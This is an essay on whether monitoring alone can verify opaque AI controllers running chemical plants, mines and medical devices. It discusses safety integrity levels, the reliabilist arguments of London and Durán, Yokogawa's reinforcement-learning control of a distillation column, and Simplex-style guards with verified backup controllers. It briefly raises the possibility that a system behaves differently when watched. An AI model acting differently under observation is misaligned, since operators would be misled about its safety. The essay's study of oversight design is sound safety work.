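# Whether monitoring alone can verify AI systems that run life support, resource extraction and manufacturing

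## What is being verified, and what counts as monitoring

Monitoring an AI system means observing it while it does its real work and comparing what happens with what should happen. Operators of chemical plants, mines, factories and hospital equipment have monitored ordinary automatic controllers this way for decades. Some now leave part of the work to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. The question is how much monitoring can prove about these systems. Suppose an AI has run a process for a year and every temperature, flow and dose stayed within its limits, but nobody can fully explain how the AI chose its actions. It is not obvious what that record shows about how the AI will run the process in the second year.

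### One control loop and the places an AI can take in it

To control the gas pressure in a vessel, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target (the setpoint) and calculates a correction, and a valve makes the correction by opening or closing slightly. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the loop repeats. An automated insulin pump uses the same kind of loop to control blood glucose. A driverless mine truck also uses one, sensing the road ahead and making corrections with its brakes and steering.

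Most plants put further layers around the loop. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates three functions. Control keeps the process within its normal operating limits. An alarm alerts an operator when the process leaves those limits. A trip acts automatically when the process passes the limits of safe operation, and it should be independent enough of the controller that one fault does not disable both. IEC (2022), a training overview from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the main standards in this field, gives an example of a trip: when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, a particular valve must open within two seconds, or the vessel may rupture.

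An AI can have several roles in this arrangement. It can advise, for example by predicting from the plant's data that a compressor will soon need repair, while a person decides what to do. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describes uses of this kind in operational technology, meaning computers that act on physical equipment. The AI can also choose the setpoint while a conventional controller moves the valve, and an engineer can restrict the range of setpoints that the controller accepts. It can replace the controller and move the valve itself, as a learned controller does on a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. It could also serve as the trip, the safety function that shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous. The two agencies think that large language models "almost certainly should not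 be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, though they also report that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks that include keeping equipment in a known safe state.

The safeguards against a wrong output depend on where the AI is used. If it advises operators, a person may catch bad advice, although the agencies warn that operators who rely on an AI may miss what it misses. If it moves valves, a wrong movement takes effect at once, and the agencies caution that trouble can escalate before any operator notices, leaving the trip as the remaining defence. If the AI is itself the trip, there may be no defence left. The argument about monitoring is mostly about AI that chooses setpoints or moves valves, because that AI runs the process.

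### Three activities that go by the name of monitoring

Monitoring most commonly means checking telemetry against thresholds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry texts and describes monitoring as continuously collecting and analysing data on a production system's operation and the quality of its predictions. This can be manual or automated, but even fully automated monitoring, as the paper describes it, ends with an alert. The paper also notes that the correct answer is often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch substitutes, such as whether incoming data still resemble the training data. Process plant operators have an advantage over most because they can measure pressure directly and know its limit, but they still have no measurement of whether the AI's last valve movement was the right one.

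Some engineers also use "monitor" to mean a guard, a component that checks the AI's commands or their effects while the system runs and can override those commands. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes this usage, though it calls the approach "runtime verification". So a vendor who promises that an AI is "continuously monitored" may mean either a dashboard or a device that can take control away from the AI.

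Another form of monitoring is periodic review of performance in the field. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a self-driving car. The main claim is that the car will not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it stays at least one metre away from them. Reviewers count violations of the one-metre rule, which they hope are far more frequent than collisions. This count is called a safety performance indicator. Too many violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while too many across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or in the argument that it was safe. The review can lead to later corrections, but it cannot prevent an imminent collision.

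Here, "monitoring alone" means watching telemetry, including periodic review by people who have only that telemetry as evidence. It excludes guards whose reliability was established separately. It also excludes part of what Bloomfield and Rushby mean by a safety performance indicator, because their indicators test claims within a written safety argument, and monitoring alone includes no such argument.

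CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to a non-AI system, which is a borderline case of monitoring. Checking whether a threshold has been crossed is monitoring, but the protection comes from the fallback, and somebody has to show that the fallback works and that the plant switches to it in time.

### Verification, validation and assurance

In ordinary speech, verifying that a system is safe means finding out that it is. Engineers divide this into validation and verification. Validation means checking that a system that met its requirements would keep people safe where it will be used. Verification means checking that the system meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby split verification into checking that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the finished system satisfies the specification, and that anything in the system that nobody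 asked for, such as the unused parts of a software library, is harmless. They say an engineer can, in principle, verify with perfect accuracy. Validation is less exact because it depends on assumptions about the outside world.

An engineer verifies the pressure vessel's trip by showing that the valve opens within two seconds at 2.6 bar. Validating the trip means showing that two seconds is soon enough. If a runaway reaction can burst the vessel in one second, a valve that passes verification may still open too late.

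Thresholds in a monitoring system have this weakness too, because a process can stay within badly chosen limits until it does harm. The IEC's overview reports an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% primarily to specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. More than 60% of the failures were therefore in the systems before they entered service. The sample is small and does not come from AI systems, but nothing about machine learning makes a wrong requirement less likely.

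Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will not cause certain harms, or will cause them no more often than a stated bound. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that making an AI more reliable does not amount to assurance. A developer may halve the number of errors and still have no grounds for saying how many remain. Engineers usually set out those grounds in an assurance case, which is a structured argument from evidence to claims. An operating record can be one piece of that evidence.

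The claim needs a number because "safe" alone is too vague to test. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its frequency. One dangerous failure in ten years may be tolerable if it bruises someone and intolerable if it stops a ventilator. Where the severity is fixed, the engineer has to bound the frequency.

A failure rate for an AI controller does not mean much unless it is tied to a specific process. The IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and decay, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in areas such as specification, software and maintenance. The weights of a learned controller do not wear out. The controller fails when the process produces conditions it handles badly, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise. The same weights could have a very low failure rate on one distillation column and a high one on a neighbouring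 column that receives a different feed.

### Failure rates and safety integrity levels

Engineers use two measures of failure. For a system that operates continuously, they use a failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. For a system that acts only when needed, such as a trip, they use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. HSE puts the dividing line at about one demand a year.

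The table gives the four safety integrity levels (SILs) that IEC (1997) set out in IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems. The conversion to years assumes a system that runs day and night.

| Level | Continuous operation: one dangerous failure in | The same in years | On demand: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | about 11 to 114 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
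| SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours | about 114 to 1,140 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours | about 1,140 to 11,400 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | about 11,400 to 114,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as "open this valve at 2.6 bar", rather than to the electronics that perform it. Suppose that without a trip a process would kill someone about once in ten years. A trip that fails once in 80 demands, which is in the SIL 1 band, cuts this to about once in 800 years. This holds only if the trip does not tend to fail on the same occasions as the controller. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in 10 demands, and perhaps once in 100 where the designers took exceptional care. A person responding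 to an alarm is therefore at best at the lower end of the SIL scale.

Under IEC 61508, if an owner has not designated a controller as a safety system, the owner may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. IEC (2003) applies the same limit in IEC 61511, the version for process plants. To claim a lower rate, the owner must treat the controller as a safety system and meet the corresponding requirements. How much anyone has to prove about an AI therefore depends on its place in the control loop. An AI that moves a valve can have a relatively high failure rate if a good independent trip backs it up, but an AI with no backup may need a rate hundreds or thousands of times lower.

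The SIL figures are also targets, not measured failure rates. The IEC accepts that engineers can predict reliability numerically only for hardware. For systematic failures, they must rely on qualitative methods and judgement. Nearly all the failures that people worry about in a learned controller are systematic.

### Why a learned controller is opaque

A neural network is opaque even though its owner can read every number in it. A conventional controller for the pressure vessel might have three adjustable numbers, and an engineer who knows the vessel can work out from them how the loop will respond to a disturbance. A neural network has weights instead, and Bloomfield and Rushby put their number in the millions or even billions for many networks. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on the training examples. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and nobody chose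 its value for a reason that an inspector could check.

Anyone with the network's file can calculate exactly what it will do with one set of sensor readings, but verification has to show that a property holds in every circumstance the system may meet. Bloomfield and Rushby say we can only hope that a network that is right on its training examples is also right on similar ones, and that no strong method guarantees it. For example, researchers have made image classifiers change their answers completely by making changes to a picture that were too small for a person to see.

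Some networks are less opaque than others, though. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for guaranteeing a network's stability under small changes in its inputs work for relatively simple systems but don't scale to something like a car's object detector. A network that controls one valve may be closer to the simple systems. They also mention progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge that it falls some way short of what assurance requires. CISA and ASD's ACSC leave open whether tools for explaining AI decisions will ever be adequate for industrial plants.

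### Three views of what monitoring can do

People who accept the points above still disagree about what verification requires. Some hold that if the AI has kept the process within its limits for long enough, its inner workings do not matter. Others hold that monitoring works only together with a separately assured means of stepping in, such as a guard with a simpler backup controller, so that safety does not depend on the AI behaving well. Others want evidence about the AI itself, from its training, analysis of its network or mathematical proof. Bloomfield and Rushby call relying on guards the "dependability" perspective and seeking assurance of the AI itself the "trustworthiness" perspective. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum and place their own work towards the dependability end.

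The disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer. How low a failure rate can a given number of failure-free hours establish? Which dangerous conditions do sensors and alarm limits miss? When they do detect one, is there time to act and a safe state to put the system in? A truck can be stopped, but a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing. Finally, does the system behave the same whether or not it is being watched, as any inference from observed behaviour must assume?

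## The view that a good operating record is enough

Plant owners and doctors already trust many things they cannot explain because they have worked so far. Some people would trust a learned controller for the same reason. They think a long enough clean record, in the conditions the process actually meets, is good reason to expect the same next year. The philosophical case for this view comes mostly from writing about medicine and computer simulation. The fullest industrial example is a single distillation column in Japan.

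### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical argument in 2019, against critics who wanted doctors to avoid diagnostic software that cannot give reasons. The critics expect software to justify its advice as a human expert would, by pointing to the causes at work. London grants that some experts can do this. A structural engineer knows how loads, materials and designs interact, so she can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam and predict how the bridge will behave. London traces this ideal to Aristotle, who also saw its limits. In Aristotle's example, a healer who knows from experience that chicken keeps people healthy may do better than a theorist who knows only that lean meat is healthy.

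London thinks medicine is often in the healer's position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century though they are still uncertain why it works. Where doctors did have an explanation, it sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A doctor's judgement about an unusual patient is often opaque too. London concludes that people who insist on explanations may choose a less accurate system over a more accurate one, and that patients then suffer missed diagnoses and needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that harm.

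Whether this carries over to a chemical plant depends partly on how well engineers understand the causes of the plant's behavior. London limits his conclusion to fields where knowledge of causes is patchy, and he accepts explanation as a ground for trust where engineers have good causal models. Engineers understand a distillation column much better than doctors understand depression. But they have not managed to automate some columns with the models they have, so some plant equipment probably falls between London's two cases.

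London also writes about systems that diagnose and predict, whereas a controller acts. In one of his examples, a neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to send them home could have killed some of them. London concludes that people should use such a system only for the exact decision it was tested on. A year of good advice to a plant's operators is therefore weak evidence of how the same AI will perform when it moves the valves itself.

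He also says developers should test a system on several datasets and look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. Before doctors rely on it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the trial. Afterwards, somebody should keep auditing it as clinical practice changes. An operating record from ordinary service has no comparison group, and it includes hard cases only if they happen to arise.

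### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek offer a more general theory, computational reliabilism. A computer simulation runs through more steps than any person could check, so if trust required checking every step, scientists could not trust their own simulations. Durán and Formanek start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a person has good grounds for a belief if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if the cup was a lucky one from a bad machine. The drinker does not need to take the machine apart. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher may likewise believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

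Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff have good reason to believe that a dose is right, even though nobody can retrace the calculation. Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations instead. If engineers write a second program to show which inputs led to a dose, that program may mislead, for instance by ignoring a variable that mattered. Staff must therefore trust the second program before they can trust its explanation, and if they may trust only programs whose workings they can see, they need a third program to explain the second.

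This is a good argument against making explanation the only ground for trust. It is a weaker argument for preferring reliability, because the tests that show a system to be reliable must themselves be reliable, which starts a similar regress. Durán and Formanek accept this and say they cannot answer where the regress ends. Durán and Jongsma would include transparency among the things that make a system trustworthy. In one passage they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

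The theory is not much use until someone says how to recognise a reliable system. Goldman's version does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons, and they name four sources for them:

- **Verification and validation:** developers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers see whether differently built models agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, gave close agreement on its timing, so the timing was probably not an artefact of either model.
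- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** developers draw on what has worked and failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own.

Durán and Formanek use "the history of implementations" to mean accumulated experience with techniques for building simulations, such as which network layouts have performed well, not the hours that one installed system has run. An operating record fits better under validation, as one kind of comparison with the real world.

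Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, is more explicit that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A reliable instrument would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including those that have not arisen and so are not in its record. Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time, but he argues that this gave nobody grounds to believe that a particular person was a criminal, because the network had no connection with anything known about crime. The example is less troubling for a controller that holds a liquid level, because the level is a physical quantity that a sensor can check.

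His point about place is more relevant to plants. By Durán's account, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations were close to those of local doctors. Durán also discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults gave patients overdoses. He lists poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of redundant safety mechanisms among the signs that its software was unreliable. So his kind of reliabilist would want to know what other safeguards would keep a wrong output from harming a patient, and telemetry from the software can't establish that, even if it shows no faults.

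Durán and Jongsma also hold that good reason to believe an output is not yet good reason to act on it, a limit that matters even more for automatic control. If a program warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both may be putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to stay involved in decisions. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), their reply to critics, they say that physicians must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the data behind it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, who are among those critics, find some of the original arguments compelling in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing and acting.

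When an AI moves a valve, its output is the action, with no step in between by design. In medicine, the review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all AI that lacks explanations. The medical literature therefore supports relying on a good operating record much more when a person still decides than when the machine acts alone.

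### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has put an AI in direct control of a working distillation column that separates two substances with similar boiling points. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR when the tests began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials, which took over JSR's synthetic-rubber and related business in April 2022. The AI has to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level, keep every product within specification, and use as much waste heat as possible to save energy.

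Until the test, operators judged how far to open the valves and entered the values by hand. Yokogawa (2022) explains why the two usual kinds of automatic control had failed. The simpler one, PID control, corrects a valve according to the size of the error, how it has built up and how fast it is changing. It copes badly with several disturbances at once, and on this column rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset the process. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model to predict the process and set targets for the PID loops, but it handles rapid vaporisation and large changes in the feed poorly. Up to 30% of control loops run in manual mode, according to expert estimates cited by van der Bijl (2023) in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, though he works for Yokogawa.

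The controller is a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm, FKDPP, in 2018. The controller trained on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. The team then ran it on past operating data to check whether it was stable and what it did at times when problems had occurred. Next they gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the column only after these checks, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for handling an AI malfunction.

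From 17 January to 21 February 2022, Yokogawa's AI controlled a distillation column for 35 days (840 hours) without a break. That is less than a hundredth of the 100,000 hours at which the lowest safety integrity level begins. Yokogawa reports that "basically, no human intervention was required" and that the products met the standard for shipment.

The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of tests. According to Yokogawa (2023), it kept the liquid levels stable through winter and summer, as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and nobody observed any problems. Steam use and the corresponding carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40% compared with manual control. That saving applies only to the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant.

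Engineers had also modified the plant during the shutdown, and the same AI model went on working without changes. This may be the most interesting result for the view that a good record is enough, because a controller that had merely adapted to the quirks of the old equipment would probably do worse on the new. The strength of the evidence depends on what the engineers changed, which Yokogawa does not say.

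All these figures come from the companies that made and bought the controller. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* repeats them as the companies' claims, and van der Bijl, who also repeats them, works for Yokogawa. A later account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, quotes Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, speaking at Yokogawa's users' conference in 2026. None of these accounts adds an independent measurement of the steam or an outside review of the operating logs.

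Sakura describes how the companies chose the column: they looked for a process that still needed frequent action by operators and had a clear control aim and useful data. That was sensible engineering, but it means the record comes from a column chosen partly because it suited the method. Operators of a plant with poorer data should not expect the same results.

The record now extends beyond the first year. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the AI still runs routinely at the Yokkaichi plant. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes several AI agents that use the same algorithm to run a unit that removes acid gases in Saudi Arabia. Preliminary results there show 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less use of electricity. These results make it less likely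 that the Yokkaichi column was a lucky exception, but they do not lengthen that column's own record, because a failure rate is specific to one process.

### Operators, drugs and real weather

Before the AI took over the column, its owner relied on people whose reasoning was also hard to inspect. An experienced operator may know to close a valve a little when snow starts without being able to say exactly why, and his manager trusts him because he has usually been right. Durán and Jongsma similarly point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Demanding more from a machine than from the person or equipment it replaces can look like a double standard.

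I think this argument is weaker than it looks, though.

A manager knows a lot about a human operator besides his record. The operator has been trained, wants to avoid being hurt in an explosion, and can notice that something looks odd, admit that he is unsure and ask for help. Knowing this about people in general lets the manager predict from years of ordinary work how the operator would handle an emergency that has never happened. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a learned controller, so predictions about it have to depend more on its record.

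The comparison with drugs is closer, because regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. But they do so after trials in which each patient is roughly a separate test and a control group shows what would have happened otherwise. The Yokkaichi run was one controller on one column, with the earlier manual operation as its only comparison, and a year of it covers each season about once.

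Field data show how an AI handles the weather, feed and maintenance work that a real column gets, including disturbances that a simulator's builders didn't think of. If the simulator was wrong about something that happens every week, a year of operation would probably expose the mistake. Even someone who wants much more evidence about an AI should want field data as well.

No one discussed here holds that a clean operating record alone can verify an opaque system in charge of a dangerous process. London comes closest. He would accept an opaque system on its results, but he wants controlled trials and a narrow, tested use. Durán and his co-authors hold a weaker version of the view, which calls for several kinds of evidence and, in medicine, a person who decides. Yokogawa and its customer relied on simulation, replayed data, operators' approval and interlocks before they had any operating record.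 Yokogawa also advertises "explainable operation" as a benefit of the algorithm.

### Good product and averted accidents

The Yokkaichi results are mostly about quality, yield, energy and labour. Yokogawa also claims that safety improved because operators no longer have to control the column by hand day and night and so make fewer errors. That is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the AI prevented. A controller could make good product through a year in which no pump failed and still respond badly when one does. If an interlock had to act, the product figures might show only a short interruption.

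The best reply is that product quality and safety on a distillation column partly depend on the same conditions. A liquid level far out of range harms the product and can also start an accident, so a year of steady levels is some evidence that the column avoided one cause of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's one-metre rule for self-driving cars relies on the same idea. The engineers at Yokkaichi also looked at how the AI responded to data from past problems.

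This reply works for accidents that begin with a drifting level, but not for a leak elsewhere or a stuck sensor that keeps showing a steady level while the real one rises. The replayed data also show only how the column responded to the operators' valve movements, not how it would have responded to the AI's. A more persuasive record would compare how often alarms sounded and interlocks tripped under the AI and under manual control. Yokogawa announced that no problems occurred, but its announcements do not include those counts.

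## The view that monitoring needs a separate means of stepping in

In addition to the existing interlocks, engineers at Yokkaichi confined the AI within rule-based limits and let operators stop it and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS Materials manager, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier," according to Control Global.

Some safety engineers would make a separate means of stepping in the main argument for safety. They treat the AI as a black box that may send a bad command at any moment, and they look for evidence about the equipment around it. Telemetry is still needed to detect trouble, but detection protects nobody unless a device separately shown to work then takes control.

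### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish an AI that has been shown to behave safely from a system that stays safe even when its AI misbehaves. They think researchers spend too much effort on showing that the AI itself is safe. An AI with a safety-critical job must meet the same standard as other safety-critical software, and testing a black box cannot provide evidence that strong. Engineers then have to use simpler kinds of AI, control how the AI learns, or discard outputs that break a set of rules. Each of these can remove some of the ability they wanted the AI for.

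Winther and Fredriksen propose not giving the AI a safety-critical job. Their example is a car that uses AI to interpret camera images. Adaptive cruise control can use those images to drive smoothly, while a separate collision-avoidance system uses radar or laser ranging and a few simple rules. A mistake by the AI may then cause a needless stop instead of a crash. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. They would also keep AI out of lane-keeping by having the car follow a cable laid in the road, which would work but requires new infrastructure.

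Bloomfield and Rushby's "dependability" perspective starts from three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can keep faults out of it, make it tolerate the faults it has, or limit the damage and recover afterwards. Conventional safety-critical software relies mainly on keeping faults out, which requires somebody to understand the software almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning, so they rely mainly on tolerance. Before the current AI systems existed, engineers had developed very similar methods for putting bought-in software of uncertain origin into critical equipment.

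Their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), therefore advises governments to require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses, and to judge the deployed system instead of the AI model alone. It also says that the more of a system AI takes over, the more people rely on making the AI itself trustworthy. A valve controller is one of the easier cases, because the sensors, valves and trips around it are conventional equipment that engineers already know how to assure.

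### How a guarded controller works

In each control cycle of the pressure vessel whose trip acts at 2.6 bar, the AI reads the sensors and sends a command. A guard compares the command, or the state of the vessel, with limits that engineers worked out beforehand. If everything is within the limits, the command goes to the valve. If not, the guard disconnects the AI and connects a backup controller. The backup may waste energy or make a poorer product, but engineers have shown that it keeps the vessel safe. If the pressure reaches 2.6 bar anyway, the trip opens its own valve whatever the two controllers are doing.

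It is hard to decide when the guard should act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits. It is recoverable if the backup controller can take over and keep the system within the recoverable states from then on. If a truck is ten metres from a wall and driving towards it at 60 km/h, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but not recoverable because it can no longer stop in time. The guard therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the state is still recoverable, before any safety limit is broken.

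Engineers commonly set the guard's switching point below the backup's safe limit by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. Suppose they have shown that the backup can hold the vessel safely if it takes over at any pressure up to 2.4 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar per second and the guard checks every two seconds, the pressure can rise by up to 0.1 bar between checks, so the guard must switch at 2.3 bar. A faster process or a slower guard needs a larger margin, which leaves the AI a smaller operating range.

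The switch can be temporary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the guard returns control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes designs that correct the command gradually instead of switching to a backup.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Control engineers call the combination of an unverified controller, a guard and a verified backup the Simplex architecture. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and reports uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Only the guard and the backup have to be simple enough to verify before they enter service. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that the plant stays under proper control even if the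 unverified controller has bugs.

This is especially useful for a learned controller. Retraining a neural network in effect produces a new controller, and the old one's operating record may be weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The proof for the guard and the backup still holds, because it never relied on the network. *S3A* likewise lists safe upgrades of the complex controller among the things Simplex supports.

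Auto GCAS, which prevents a plane from flying into the ground, is a working example. Its backup controller performs a predefined manoeuvre, rolling the plane and then pulling up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that one school of thought would require heavy verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current standards themselves.

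ASTM International, a standards organisation, has written this approach into a standard for aircraft, F3269. Bloomfield and Rushby cite its 2017 edition, for unmanned aircraft, as an endorsement of runtime checking. Winther and Fredriksen cite the 2021 edition and describe it as a framework for run-time assurance, which keeps a system safe through checks and interventions while it operates. The framework is an alternative to design-time assurance, which means showing before use that the complex function itself meets its safety requirements. For a chemical plant, F3269 is a precedent from another industry.

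*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the guard and the backup run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the AI, a crash of that system may disable all three at once. *S3A* describes a variant called System-Level Simplex, in which engineers avoid this by putting the guard and the backup on a separate processor.

Some processes are also hard to control with anything simple enough to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to verify the backup controller beforehand by checking its behaviour at runtime too. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoid collisions even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. They prove that the arrangement is safe, but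 the proof relies on the runtime checks, so engineers still need a sound way to predict what the commands will do.

### Checking commands and checking the plant

A guard can check the commands the AI sends to the valve or the state of the plant that results. Winther and Fredriksen see an advantage in checking the plant's state if it changes slowly enough. To check commands, engineers have to write rules for acceptable commands based on what they already know. The guard then discards any command that breaks those rules, even one that is better than anything a conventional controller would have sent. If the guard checks the plant's state instead, the AI can send any command until the plant nears the edge of the region from which the backup can recover.

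The disadvantage is delay, because by the time the plant's state looks wrong, the bad command has already taken effect. This probably matters little on the Yokkaichi column, where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. But in a vessel that can burst within a second, the guard may have to stop the command before the valve moves. A stuck sensor can also hide a dangerous state from the guard. A check on commands helps a little, because it can reject an extreme valve movement even when every sensor reading looks normal.

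Engineers can monitor both the system's state and its proposed actions, as the guard in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* does. *S3A* also monitors the state of the computer itself, because an intruder may have altered the software before the plant shows any effect.

### Adding an AI to a plant with a trip and to one without

Winther and Fredriksen apply these ideas to two cases in which an owner adds AI to an existing system.

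In one case, the plant already has a controller that works fairly well and a separate safety function that engineers have shown to be safe enough. The owner keeps the old controller and adds the AI and a monitor. In each cycle, the monitor chooses whether the AI or the old controller runs the next one. This is meant to keep the AI from triggering the safety function too often. The owner's new safety task is to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function, for example by overloading a network it uses. Because the safety argument doesn't depend on what the AI has learned, Winther and Fredriksen would even let it keep learning while it runs the plant.

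In the other case, there is no separate safety function, and the control system itself keeps the process safe. The monitor and the old controller must now prevent accidents, so the owner has to support three claims:

- **Detection and transfer:** the monitor can detect that the system is outside its set bounds and hand control to the old controller before the system becomes unsafe.
- **Recovery:** the old controller can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
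- **Non-interference:** neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail at this.

Winther and Fredriksen think existing theory can support the claims about detection and recovery. One tool is the control barrier function, which engineers use to define a safe region mathematically and find commands that keep the system inside it. Non-interference is a problem familiar from conventional safety systems, but it is not trivial. They prefer a separate safety function but consider the other arrangement viable in many situations, depending on how fast the process can become dangerous.

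The old controller's good record supports the recovery claim less than it appears to. That record comes from running the process continuously, so the controller mostly handled conditions that its own earlier actions had led to. As a backup, it takes over only when something is already going wrong, perhaps with the plant in a condition it would never have produced itself. Winther and Fredriksen accept that engineers must show that it stays safe in this new role.

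Owners also want to use AI where there is no good automatic controller to fall back on, as on the column at Yokkaichi, which conventional automatic control could not handle. But a backup does not have to do the AI's job well. It may be enough for it to hold the column in a safe condition or shut it down, even if this spoils some product.

### How often the AI calls on the trip

Winther and Fredriksen say that safety will be "as before" when an independent safety function is in place. This is true only if the AI does not trigger that function more often than the old controller did.

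Suppose that a trip fails once in every 1,000 demands, and that each failure leads to an accident. The accident rate is the number of demands per year multiplied by the chance that the trip fails on each one:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the AI causes one demand a year, the accident rate is 1 × 1/1,000, or one accident in 1,000 years. If it causes ten demands a year, the rate is one accident in 100 years. The trip is as reliable as before, but accidents are ten times as frequent. To get back to one accident in 1,000 years, the owner must either install a trip that fails only once in 10,000 demands or prevent nine out of ten demands from reaching the trip.

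The guard and the backup controller are responsible for stopping them. Nuclear plants have a similar middle layer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the reactor, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system that provides the main safety guarantee. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

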